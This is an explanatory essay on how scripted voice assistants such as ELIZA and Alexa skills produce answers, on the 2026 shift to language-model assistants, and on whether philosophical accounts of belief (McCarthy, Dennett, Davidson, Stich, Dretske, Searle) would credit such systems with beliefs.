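# Can scripted voice assistants be told apart from systems that hold beliefs?

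## How does a scripted voice assistant produce its answers?

A voice assistant is a program that takes a spoken request and responds with speech, an action, or both. The best-known voice assistants, Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, spread during the 2010s across phones, speakers, televisions and cars. For most of that decade they were scripted systems. A scripted system is a program whose designers fixed in advance its response to each kind of input it recognises, even if learned software does the recognising. Since 2025 Amazon, Google and Apple have been moving their assistants onto language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to act as an assistant.

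People say that voice assistants, scripted or not, "think" the shop is closed or "know" when the alarm should ring. Taken literally, this means the assistants have beliefs, or take things to be true. Philosophers disagree about what more a belief requires, and the answer to whether an assistant has beliefs may well depend on whether it runs prepared responses. We therefore need to explain how scripted assistants work first, and the clearest example of the mechanism is sixty years old.

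### ELIZA

Users of ELIZA typed rather than spoke, on a typewriter connected to a computer at MIT, and the program typed back. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, described its method in *ELIZA* (1966) and printed a complete script as an appendix. A script is a separate list of words and rules that the program reads in, and other people could write their own (Welsh and German ones existed by 1966). The printed script, known as DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's statements as questions.

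The program reads a message from left to right and looks up each word in the script's dictionary. An entry can replace the word with another, so that "my" becomes "your", "me" becomes "you" and "you" becomes "I". It can also mark the word as a keyword and give it a rank. The program bases its reply on the highest-ranked keyword. Weizenbaum explained the need for ranks with the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me". If the program used "I" because it came first, the reply might be "You say you know everybody laughed at you". If "everybody" has a higher rank, the program can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead. At a comma or full stop, the program deletes the text that follows if it has already found a keyword, and the text before if it has not, so it only ever transforms a single phrase or sentence.

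Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into numbered pieces. Each template has several reassembly rules, which are reply frames with numbers where the pieces go. The program tries the templates in order until one fits, then uses the next reply frame on that template's list, returning to the first frame after the last has been used.

One line from the sample conversation, "My mother takes care of me", can be followed through the printed script from end to end.

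1. "My" has an entry. The program replaces it with "your" and notes a keyword of rank 2. "Mother" carries a tag, FAMILY, but no reply rules. "Takes", "care" and "of" have no entries. "Me" becomes "you". The text is now "your mother takes care of you", and MY is its only keyword.
2. The first template under MY calls for any words, then "your", then any words, then a word with the FAMILY tag, then any words. It fits. Pieces 1 and 3 are empty, piece 2 is "your", piece 4 is "mother", and piece 5 is "takes care of you".
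3. This template has four reply frames. The user's previous message, about getting along with her mother, had matched the same template and used the first frame, "Tell me more about your family". The second frame is "Who else in your family" followed by piece 5.
4. The program types "Who else in your family takes care of you".

The user then typed "My father", and the program used the third frame ("your" plus piece 4) to reply "Your father". If she had typed the line about her mother one turn earlier, the program would have replied differently, because the counter would have been at a different position. The procedure does not depend on what piece 5 means. If she had typed "My mother glorps" in place of that line, the program would have replied "Who else in your family glorps". Weizenbaum made the same point with another nonsense word, noting that a rule for "I am BLAH" works whatever BLAH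 means.

When a message contains no keyword, the program can use one of four stock remarks, such as "Please go on", or return to something the user said earlier. Whenever MY is the leading keyword in a sentence, the program stores a transformed copy of that sentence in a queue, and it may use the copy later when a message has no keyword. Near the start of the sample conversation, the user types that her boyfriend made her come here. At the end she types only "Bullies", which is not in the dictionary. The program takes the frame "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your" and adds "boyfriend made you come here" from the queue, which makes the reply read like a therapist's sudden insight.

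Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can ask to hear about boats without seeming never to have heard of them. Users assumed the therapist had the knowledge that the program lacked, and some were hard to convince that no human was typing. Weizenbaum was willing to call the script, loosely, a model of certain aspects of the world. Its rule for "everybody", for example, rests on his hypothesis that someone who speaks of everybody usually has somebody in mind. But the program contains only a reply template attached to the word, not the hypothesis itself. An hour of conversation about somebody's mother would change only a few counters and the queue of stored sentences in ELIZA.

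The ELIZA program that ran in the 1960s did not always match the one in the article. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), a study of recovered source code, found that the code lacked the stack of lower-ranked keywords, the rule for falling back on the next keyword, and the rule for rewriting a sentence and passing it to another keyword's rules. The exchange above needs none of these. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes a construction that uses the rewriting rule to make an ELIZA script do the work of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, with the sentence as its tape and the keywords as its states. "Scripted" therefore describes where a program's responses came from rather than what the program could compute.

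### "Set an alarm for seven"

A classic voice assistant has more stages than ELIZA, and engineers built several of them in a quite different way.

The first step is detecting the wake word. A small detector on the device runs continuously and scores incoming sound for its similarity to one word or phrase, such as "Alexa". Educative's *Intro to Utterances, Intents, and Slots*, a course for developers, begins its account of the interaction with this step. The rest of the system starts processing the sound that follows only after a match. Speech recognition then turns that sound into text. Engineers train the recogniser on large collections of recorded speech with transcripts, rather than writing rules for how each word sounds in each accent. Its output is the most likely string of words given the sound, so it chooses between "seven" and "eleven" by probability.

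Next the system works out what kind of request the text is. Outside developers can build "skills", small applications that run through Alexa, and Amazon's instructions to them show how this step is set up. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* defines an intent as an action that fulfils a spoken request, and slots as the optional details that an intent takes. The developer also supplies sample utterances, which are phrases a user might say. For an intent called PlanMyTrip, Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots* suggests "i want to visit portland" and "i'm driving to portland to go hiking". An alarm skill could similarly have an intent called SetAlarm with a slot called Time, and sample utterances such as "set an alarm for {Time}" and "wake me at {Time}".

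A user's words need not match a sample phrase exactly. Amazon's *Best Practices for Sample Utterances and Custom Slot Type Values* describes the sample phrases as "hints" that raise the chance of the right choice. In the forum thread *Why are my sentences returning my intent*, a developer asked why unlisted sentences kept triggering an intent, and was told that a machine-learning algorithm uses the sample phrases to build a model that also matches similar ones. "Get me up at seven" can therefore trigger SetAlarm even if nobody listed it. Amazon's *5 ways to build a better interaction model for your alexa skill* warns that an unlisted phrase that works today may stop working after Amazon changes its models. It also warns that putting the same phrase under two intents, such as "stop" under both the stop and the cancel intent, leads to inconsistent results.

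Once the assistant has chosen the intent, it puts "seven" into the Time slot. C# Corner's *Create Utterances And Prompts In An Alexa Skill Dialog Model* uses an intent for registering a birthday to show how a developer marks some slots as required and writes the prompts that ask for them. If the user had said only "set an alarm", the device would play one of these prompts, perhaps "For what time?"

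The developer's own code then receives very little information. A developer's note, *Intents you define and upload to Amazon*, reproduces one such message from July 2015. Apart from identifiers and a time stamp, it contains only the name of the intent, GetVolume, and one slot, Room, with the value "kitchen". It includes no recording or transcript. For the alarm, the equivalent would be SetAlarm and 07:00. Ordinary code then adds an entry to a list of alarms, puts the time into a template such as "Alarm set for {Time}", and passes the sentence to a speech synthesiser. Whether the entry in the list could count as a belief needs separate treatment.

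Some of these pairings are simple enough to print as a table. ServiceNow's *Supported Alexa intents*, a help page for business software that connects to Alexa, lists phrases with their effects. "Help me" displays a help message, and "cancel", "never mind" and "forget it" end the conversation. "Shut up" has the same effect as "stop".

Parts of a scripted voice assistant are learned. Speech recognition and the choice of intent are both statistical, and both improved greatly with more data. "Scripted" describes the parts that people wrote: the list of intents, the slots, the actions and the sentences. In ELIZA, people also wrote the recognition rules by hand, one dictionary entry at a time, which is why the whole script fits in an appendix. A better recogniser lets an Alexa user ask for an alarm in more ways, but it doesn't expand the list of things she can ask for.

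### A sentence that no developer foresaw

Suppose a user tells the alarm skill, "Wake me when the rain stops". The developer planned for times of day and never thought of weather.

In the early design, "Wake me when the rain stops" would probably have gone to the nearest intent. In the support-forum thread *Default answer for unrecognized intent*, Dani reported that random phrases matching none of the sample utterances were still assigned to one of the defined intents, and that the "I don't understand" message at the end of the program never played. Support staff replied that Alexa always tries to map what the user said to some intent. The sentence might well have landed on SetAlarm with an empty Time slot. The device would then have played that slot's prompt, "For what time?", which a user could take for a reasonable follow-up question.

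In July 2018, Amazon added FallbackIntent, a catch-all for unexpected requests. Amazon's *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* (2018) presented it as a way to steer people back to phrases that map to an intent. Viscuso (2019), in *The Built-In FallbackIntent, PhoneNumber Slot (Beta), and Ordinal Slot (Beta)*, says that customers often make such "out-of-domain requests". The catch-all is partly learned. According to Amazon's *Built-in Fallback Intent Now Available in Hindi* (2020), the system automatically builds a model of out-of-domain speech from the skill's own phrases and a database of samples from elsewhere, and rebuilds it whenever the developer changes the skill. The fallback applies when that model matches a request more reliably than any of the skill's other intents. Developers can raise the fallback's sensitivity so that it catches more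 requests.

However, the reply to the unforeseen sentence is also written in advance. Amazon's Japanese-language announcement of the feature describes the usual reply as a prompt that tells the user the skill cannot handle the request and directs her back to what it can do. Here the prompt might be "I can set an alarm for a time of day. What time would you like?"

ELIZA's "Please go on" also handles input the program can't match, but its aim is the opposite of FallbackIntent's. Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a practical language system would first have to switch to revealing it. FallbackIntent roughly makes that switch, but it doesn't make the system any better at handling requests about rain. For that, the developer, rather than the system, has to learn from the record of past requests that people want alarms tied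 to the weather, and then write a new intent with its own slots, action and reply.

### The assistants at the end of 2026

All of this describes a design that its makers are now retiring, at different speeds and not everywhere.

Two identical Echo speakers could be running quite different systems under the same name, depending on whether their owners have moved to Alexa+. Amazon has been testing Alexa+ since February 2025. The service runs on language models from Amazon's Nova family and from Anthropic, and it opened to American Prime subscribers on 4 February 2026 (MacRumors, *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members*, 2026). They could switch by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+". Canada and Mexico already had Alexa+ when it came to Britain in March (MacRumors, *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access*, 2026), where owners of existing devices had to register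 for an invitation. In October, Amazon announced tablets with Alexa+ built in (Keith, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*, 2026), and early access began in Japan on 29 October (ケータイ Watch, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*, 2026).

Google's change is more abrupt. The company announced in March 2025 that Gemini, its language-model assistant, would replace Google Assistant on most Android phones, then delayed the change into 2026 (BGR, *Why Is Google Getting Rid Of Assistant?*). The removal began on 4 September. By the end of that month it appeared widespread to Li (2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*), and Simons (2026, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*) could no longer find the option to switch back on three phones. According to InfoCity's *Голосового помощника Google Assistant 4 сентября отключат на Android-устройствах* (2026),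 Google Assistant remains for now on smart speakers and displays, televisions with Google TV, cars with built-in Google services, and phones that cannot run Gemini, so some households will have used both assistants that autumn.

Apple promised a rebuilt Siri in 2024, postponed it, and announced it again in June 2026 as Siri AI. Two reports describe it as a language-model assistant that relies on Google's technology, but they differ on which model it uses. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* says it runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Wccftech's *Apple Rebuilds Siri AI With Models Distilled From Google’s Gemini* says Apple trained its own models on Gemini's output, a process called distillation, and that no Gemini model runs on the devices themselves.

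Siri AI has been released, but not to everybody. Apple's newsroom dates the release of the new system software to 14 September 2026. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* describes an English-only beta that users had to turn on themselves, sometimes after a wait. Apple did not offer it in China, or on iPhones, iPads and watches in the European Union. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reports that Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October, but that Siri AI was still unavailable on those devices in the European Union. In mid-November, MacRumors reported an update that brought Siri AI to older Apple TV boxes. International Business Times' *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* notes that many older iPhones get the new operating system without the new Siri.

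A voice assistant that uses a language model still relies on code that people wrote. ETV Bharat's *Google Begins Phasing Out Assistant For Gemini On Android From September 4* (2026) lists alarms and timers among Gemini's duties. Predicting text cannot make a phone ring at seven, so the model's output has to become a command with a specific time, which ordinary code carries out. Apple's version is partly public, and there too the model interprets the request while people write the actions. Siri AI can act inside other companies' apps because developers expose particular actions to it through a framework called App Intents, according to Digital Trends' *Siri AI is finally here with iOS 27*.

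A maker could go further and send the most common requests, such as "stop" or "set a timer", straight to a fixed command with a stock confirmation, leaving only the rest to the language model. That would be faster and more predictable, and some products may well work this way, but the account of App Intents describes prepared actions, not prepared sentences. A device with this design would contain both kinds of system, and the request would determine which one answered. A claim about what "Alexa" or "Siri" believes therefore doesn't identify a particular system unless it specifies the version, the device and sometimes the request.

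Two smart speakers are asked about the weather, and both answer "It is raining". The first is scripted. It matches the question to a weather intent, gets a code for rain at the owner's postcode from a weather service, and uses a template to turn the code into a sentence that a developer wrote years earlier. The second uses a language model, which receives the same weather report and composes the sentence itself. Both answers are true for the same reason. What would have to be true of either device's internal workings or later behaviour for it to believe that it is raining?

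## What would a system need in order to hold a belief?

Philosophers agree on some features of belief. If a woman believes that it is raining, she has a state that is about the weather, could be wrong about it, and affects what she does. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and has its effects because of what it stands for. Philosophers disagree about what else belief requires, and about whether the believer's inner workings matter at all.

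Much of the argument is about thermostats rather than talking machines. People agree on how a thermostat works, so two people who disagree about whether it has beliefs are probably disagreeing about what a belief is.

### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made the best-known case that thermostats have beliefs in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, when the thermostat believes that the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message to that effect.

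McCarthy ascribed no further beliefs to his thermostat. It has no opinion on whether the heat is on, on the weather, or on who won the battle of Waterloo, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. He also didn't think we need to credit it with understanding the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the device.

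He also distinguished whether such talk is legitimate from whether it is useful. He defined ascribing a belief to a machine as legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behavior, or repair or improve it. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but of very little use, since we can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. He admitted that he pressed the point partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. He did find a small benefit in using it to describe thermostats as a class. Their mechanisms for measuring temperature vary more than the beliefs we would ascribe to them, so "it believes the room is too cold" describes something that differently built thermostats share.

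Ascribing beliefs to a system is more useful the less we know about its mechanism. McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If the system won't run somebody's program, perhaps it believes that he doesn't want to run it, or that he has used up his quota. A technician can often test these guesses while knowing little about the code. McCarthy reasoned in the same way when the upstairs of his house overheated. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The actual cause was a valve that had stuck when a controller tried to shut off the hot water. McCarthy saw no reason to credit the system with knowing that its attempt had failed, and it could not report the failure or allow for it.

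If somebody cut the wires between the thermostat and the furnace, McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so may help a person fix it. His excuse, as he called it, is that we are entitled to classify the thing as a broken temperature control system rather than a collection of parts.

McCarthy limited such ascriptions by proposing standards for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once. The set should contain some obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, be as consistent as possible, and change in a reasonable way as information comes in. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should prefer a small set of beliefs to a large one that explains the behaviour equally well, which is why we ascribe none to a stone. The thermostat meets these standards fairly well, although it doesn't reason. McCarthy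 found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, which are more complicated than thermostats, so he concluded that complexity isn't the main test.

McCarthy's argument is weakest on legitimacy as he defined it, because it isn't obvious that ascribing a belief to a thermostat expresses the same information as ascribing it to a person. If Ann believes that the room is too cold, we can expect her to put on a jumper, shut a window or complain, depending on what else she believes and wants, whereas if the thermostat believes it, we can expect only one signal to the furnace. McCarthy could reply that both ascriptions describe a state that registers cold and leads to action against it, and that Ann's other beliefs account for the rest. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether such a state is enough for belief.

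### Belief as the best interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a verdict close to McCarthy's, but through a general theory of belief that starts from prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

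Dennett attributes to the system, as beliefs, all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion, and even then it arises from mostly true beliefs. For example, a man who mistakenly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is still right that he is in a bar.

Dennett then turns this strategy into a theory of belief. He holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. On this theory, we can attribute a belief to a system without first finding a matching item inside it.

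Dennett himself raised the objection that the intentional stance could count everything as a believer, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. We could interpret the lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This interpretation correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett's answer is that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no predictive power that we lacked.

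A harder objection, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick, is that belief now seems to depend on the observer's ignorance. Engineers can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, and Martians with a complete command of physics could predict us the same way, so it seems we would stop being believers when they arrived. Dennett grants that the Martians could do this but argues that they would still miss a real pattern. A Martian might work out every finger movement and vocal vibration of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, yet not see that indefinitely many other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

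Dennett imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. The human hears Mrs Gardner take a call from someone who is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian can predict the same thing only through an enormous calculation, which includes the car slowing at an intersection five miles away and so missing another vehicle. We choose whether to use the intentional stance, but whether it works doesn't depend on our choice. I think the contest is the best argument for Dennett's account, because it shows how belief could be an objective matter even if no separate brain state corresponds to each belief.

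Dennett counts even the thermostat as a believer, though he calls it as degenerate a case as could hold our attention. He first suggests that it has about half a dozen beliefs, then makes their content less specific. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to other equipment. So all we can say is that it believes that some A is too F or too G.

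Dennett then improves the thermostat in stages. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He lets it choose the boiler fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs that the same inner organisation could do, until we can hardly imagine it doing anything except controlling the heating in a room. Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He finds "no magic moment" between the simple device and a system that really represents its world.

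Dennett dismissed the lectern because we learn nothing new about it from the intentional stance, but an engineer learns nothing new about a thermostat that way either. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett offers a tighter condition, that talk of belief is worth having when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal, for example, seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. "It wanted food and did what it thought would provide it" does cover them. A thermostat's switchings already share a simple mechanism, so it fails this condition, though Dennett's improved version might meet it.

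Bennett's condition still doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the believer. Many of Dennett's critics think some mechanisms would disqualify a system however well it behaved. The standard example is Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up every reply in a giant table.

### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Donald Davidson also thought that believers are creatures we can interpret as rational, but he set the bar so high that dogs don't reach it. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs the argument from two of his essays, one of them *Rational Animals*:

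1. Anything that has desires, hopes, fears or other attitudes of this kind has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So anything that has attitudes of this kind has language.

Davidson supported the second step, which looks odd, by appealing to surprise. In his example, retold on the blog Notes from the Wired, you believe there is a coin in your pocket, look, and are surprised to find none. If you had no belief about a coin, the empty pocket would not have surprised you. Davidson thought surprise involves an awareness that what you believed differs from what is so, which is a belief about a belief. He brought language into the argument because he thought we get the idea of an objective world, one that may differ from how we take it to be, only by sharing that world with another person and communicating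 about it.

Roskies argues that no single reading of "the concept of belief" makes all the steps true. Psychologists often test for the concept by checking whether a child can attribute a false belief to someone else, and many hold that children can't do this until about the age of four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. Other psychologists find signs of this ability in infants. If they are right, the concept doesn't depend on language, and the third step fails instead.

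On a weaker reading, a believer only has to grasp that the world can differ from how they take it to be. Roskies responds by citing experiments on infants too young to speak. Wynn (1992) put one toy and then another behind a screen while infants as young as five months watched. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if they saw only one toy. Looking longer may be a simpler reaction than the surprise Davidson had in mind, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. But Davidson himself offered surprise as the outward sign of having the concept, so his defenders have to explain what the infants' reaction lacks.

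Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, interprets Davidson as arguing only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. This more modest claim is easier to defend, and it makes his condition a limit on our evidence rather than on what can have beliefs.

A thermostat fails Davidson's test on any of these readings of the concept. It switches on the heat when the room is colder than the setting, but none of its states is about its own earlier state being mistaken. Adding a voice wouldn't help by itself, because Davidson used "language" to mean the ability to express one's thoughts and understand other people's, and a loudspeaker that plays sentences doesn't show that ability.

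### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Someone who believes that it is raining will usually take an umbrella, say yes if asked whether it is, conclude that the washing on the line is getting wet, and feel surprised if she steps out into sunshine. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), holds that to have the belief is to fit enough of this pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to do or undergo something in certain conditions. Such patterns include tendencies to act and speak, to draw conclusions, and to have certain feelings and conscious thoughts.

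Earlier philosophers had tried to define belief by outward behaviour alone. McCarthy objected that one mental state can stop another from showing, as when a man thinks his listener is thick-headed but is too polite to say so. Schwitzgebel's account can handle this case better than strict behaviourism can, because politeness excuses the man's silence and he still has the private reactions that go with the belief.

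Schwitzgebel's account works best for people who neither clearly hold nor clearly lack a belief. A man might sincerely say that his neighbourhood is safe but cross the street whenever a stranger approaches. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know what the man tends to do, say, infer and feel, there is no further fact to discover about whether he believes it. He is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. Some philosophers would say he does believe it, because they think the states behind speech respond better to evidence or connect better with the rest of his thinking. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* replies that verbal states are less sophisticated than they might seem and non-verbal states more so. It concludes that both meet the proposed standards imperfectly and are equally good candidates for belief.

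A thermostat has perhaps one of the tendencies that go with believing a room is cold. It draws no conclusions, and there is no reason to think it feels anything. On this account it is a very poor match for a believer, though there is no exact number of tendencies a believer must have.

The usual objection is that citing dispositions describes behaviour without explaining it. We say that the woman took her umbrella because she believed it was raining. If that belief partly consists in a tendency to take umbrellas, the explanation seems to explain little, like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it tends to make people sleepy. A defender can reply that the tendency belongs to a large pattern, so the explanation helps us predict what else she will do. Some philosophers still want to know which inner state produces the pattern.

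### Belief as a state with a role inside the system

Functionalists identify a mental state by what causes it, what it interacts with, and what it brings about. They often take a belief to be a representation stored in the mind, with a content such as "it is raining". A person can acquire this representation by looking out of the window or from a phone call. It then combines with other beliefs ("the washing is outside") and with desires (for dry clothes) to produce an action, such as bringing in the washing. Combined with a different desire, the same representation could lead the person to stay at home.

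The best reason to expect something like this comes from Dennett. A brain is finite, yet it handles an almost unlimited range of situations, sentences and skills. When engineers try to build a system with that range, a ten per cent increase in what it must handle can make it many times more complex internally. A brain must therefore use some compact scheme of representation with reusable parts, and human language is our only model of such a scheme. Dennett thought some version of this hypothesis would probably prove correct. He also warned that it is a further empirical claim, because the pattern in someone's behaviour can be real without a matching pattern in her head.

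Plenty of stored information doesn't seem to be belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called states that help produce our beliefs without being beliefs themselves "subdoxastic". One of his examples comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed each eye a 100-by-100 grid of random black and white dots. If the two grids were identical, the person saw no depth. If a section of one grid was shifted slightly sideways, that section seemed to float in front of or behind the rest. The person believes that some dots look nearer but can't say why. Her visual system has measured the mismatch between her two eyes, but it would be odd to say that she has a belief about the size of the mismatch.

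Stich identified two differences. We can normally report our beliefs and become conscious of them, but we can't do this with the measurement of the dots. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable other beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule of grammar holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also come to believe that the rule holds, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken. But if your brain merely uses the rule to process speech, you will go on speaking in accordance with it without drawing that conclusion, because your general reasoning can't get at the information.

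The isolation also holds in the other direction. You could come to believe, based on a trustworthy person's report or an instrument reading, that one dot is out of line, but neither would put your visual system into the state that measures the mismatch.

Gilbert Harman took the opposite view, which Stich discusses in the later part of his paper. Harman argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that because inference relates beliefs to beliefs, the states involved must be beliefs too. Stich was willing to accept the inferences but rejected the assumption that only beliefs can take part in them. That seems the better choice, because if we used "belief" for everything from the retina upwards, we would need a new word for the states that general reasoning can use.

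Stich's two marks might not always go together. A later essay with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes an imaginary person who can consciously judge that a principle of syntax is true, and who believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it is, but who isn't disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. She believes the principle if the test is conscious access, but arguably not if it is inference. The choice of test matters a great deal for machines, because we can at least investigate how widely a machine uses a piece of information, while there is no agreed test for whether the machine is conscious of it.

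In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for any other property G she has a conception of, and that b is F, for any other thing b she can think about. Philosophers call this the generality constraint. A child who can think that the soup is hot and that the bath is deep should be able to think that the bath is hot. This ability is meant to show that she has a concept of heat, which she can apply to new things, rather than a fixed reaction to soup. Taken strictly, the constraint may exclude animals that many people would count as believers.

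A thermostat clearly fails these conditions. Its "too cold" state has no effect except to turn on the furnace. It can't think that the soup is too cold, or that the room is too small, because the separate parts of "The room is too cold" exist only in our description of its state. The state isn't even subdoxastic, since subdoxastic states help to produce beliefs and a thermostat has none.

### How can a state be wrong?

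None of these conditions explains what makes an inner state mistaken. Smoke is evidence of fire because fires cause smoke, but smoke from a stage machine isn't mistaken about anything. A detector in a frog's visual system can respond to flies and also to small dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it. If a state stood for whatever causes it, the detector would stand for "fly or pellet" and would never be mistaken.

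Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both looked for the answer in functions. A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping blood, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts exist now. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating something even when it fails to do so. If natural selection preserved the frog's detector because it led frogs to food, then a frog whose detector is set off by a pellet has mistakenly represented the pellet as food.

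It can be hard to say what a state's function is. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this guides them downwards, away from surface water with more oxygen than they can tolerate. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim upwards and die. They have made a mistake about where the oxygen is only if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-poor water. If the function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, the magnets worked correctly and the bacteria died because they had been moved. Millikan, who set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), settles such cases by looking at whatever uses the state, which here is the alignment of the magnets. Swimming in the direction of that alignment helped the bacteria's ancestors only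 when it led to oxygen-poor water, so the alignment represents oxygen-poor water.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske counted a representation as a belief only if it came to control behaviour through the individual's own learning, because of what it indicates. A bird that eats a foul-tasting butterfly and vomits may afterwards avoid butterflies with those markings. Its inner response to the markings now controls its behaviour because the markings went with a bad meal. If the bird also avoids a harmless butterfly with similar markings, the mistake is its own.

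A thermostat can go wrong too. Many contain a metal strip that bends as it warms. If someone holds a match under the strip in a freezing room, the heat will stay off. We can call this an error because the strip's function is to indicate the room's temperature. But it has that function because engineers knew how the metal bends and wired it to the furnace for that reason. The thermostat itself learned nothing, so on Dretske's account it has a representation borrowed from its makers, and no belief.

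Davidson invented an awkward case for this approach in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of a man. The copy walks out, remarks on the rain and asks for an umbrella. It has no history of selection or learning, so on this approach none of its states has a function, and it doesn't believe that it is raining. Millikan accepts this result. On Dennett's account, the copy would have beliefs from its first step, because the intentional stance would predict its behavior as well as it predicts anyone's. I doubt that many people's intuitions about this case are firm enough to settle the matter. But if history is essential, no test of what a system can do now would be enough to show that it has beliefs.

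### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle took McCarthy's claim that thermostats can have beliefs as a sign that the thinking behind it had already gone wrong. Human beliefs can be strong or hesitant, dogmatic or superstitious, and Searle found it absurd to look for any of these qualities in a piece of metal on the wall. He argued that a theory of the mind has failed if it can't tell minds from thermostats.

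In his own argument, Searle imagines a program that answers questions in written Chinese so well that nobody can distinguish it from a Chinese speaker. He then imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with the program written out in English, along with paper, pencils and filing cabinets. People push Chinese characters under the door. He looks up what to do with characters of those shapes, follows the instructions, and pushes other characters back. The people outside get excellent answers, though Searle understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer that runs the program does nothing that he isn't doing, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either, because handling symbols by their shape is not enough to know what they mean.

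Many critics argue that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. The system includes the instructions, the stored papers and the work he does with them. In this argument, known as the systems reply, Searle is like a single brain cell, which nobody expects to understand English.

Searle responded that he could, in principle, memorise the instructions and work entirely in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. But defenders of the reply can say that this only moves the second system inside him. One computer can run a program that imitates another, and the imitated machine may have a file open that the host's own programs have no record of. Likewise, the process that Searle runs might represent things that Searle doesn't. If somebody asked in Chinese what the weather was like,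 the answer would depend on information in the Chinese program, not on what Searle believes about the weather.

I think the systems reply rebuts Searle's argument, because his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it. But the reply doesn't show that the system understands anything, and Searle complained that his opponents simply assumed this. To decide whether the system understands, we would need one of the accounts of belief that his argument was supposed to undermine.

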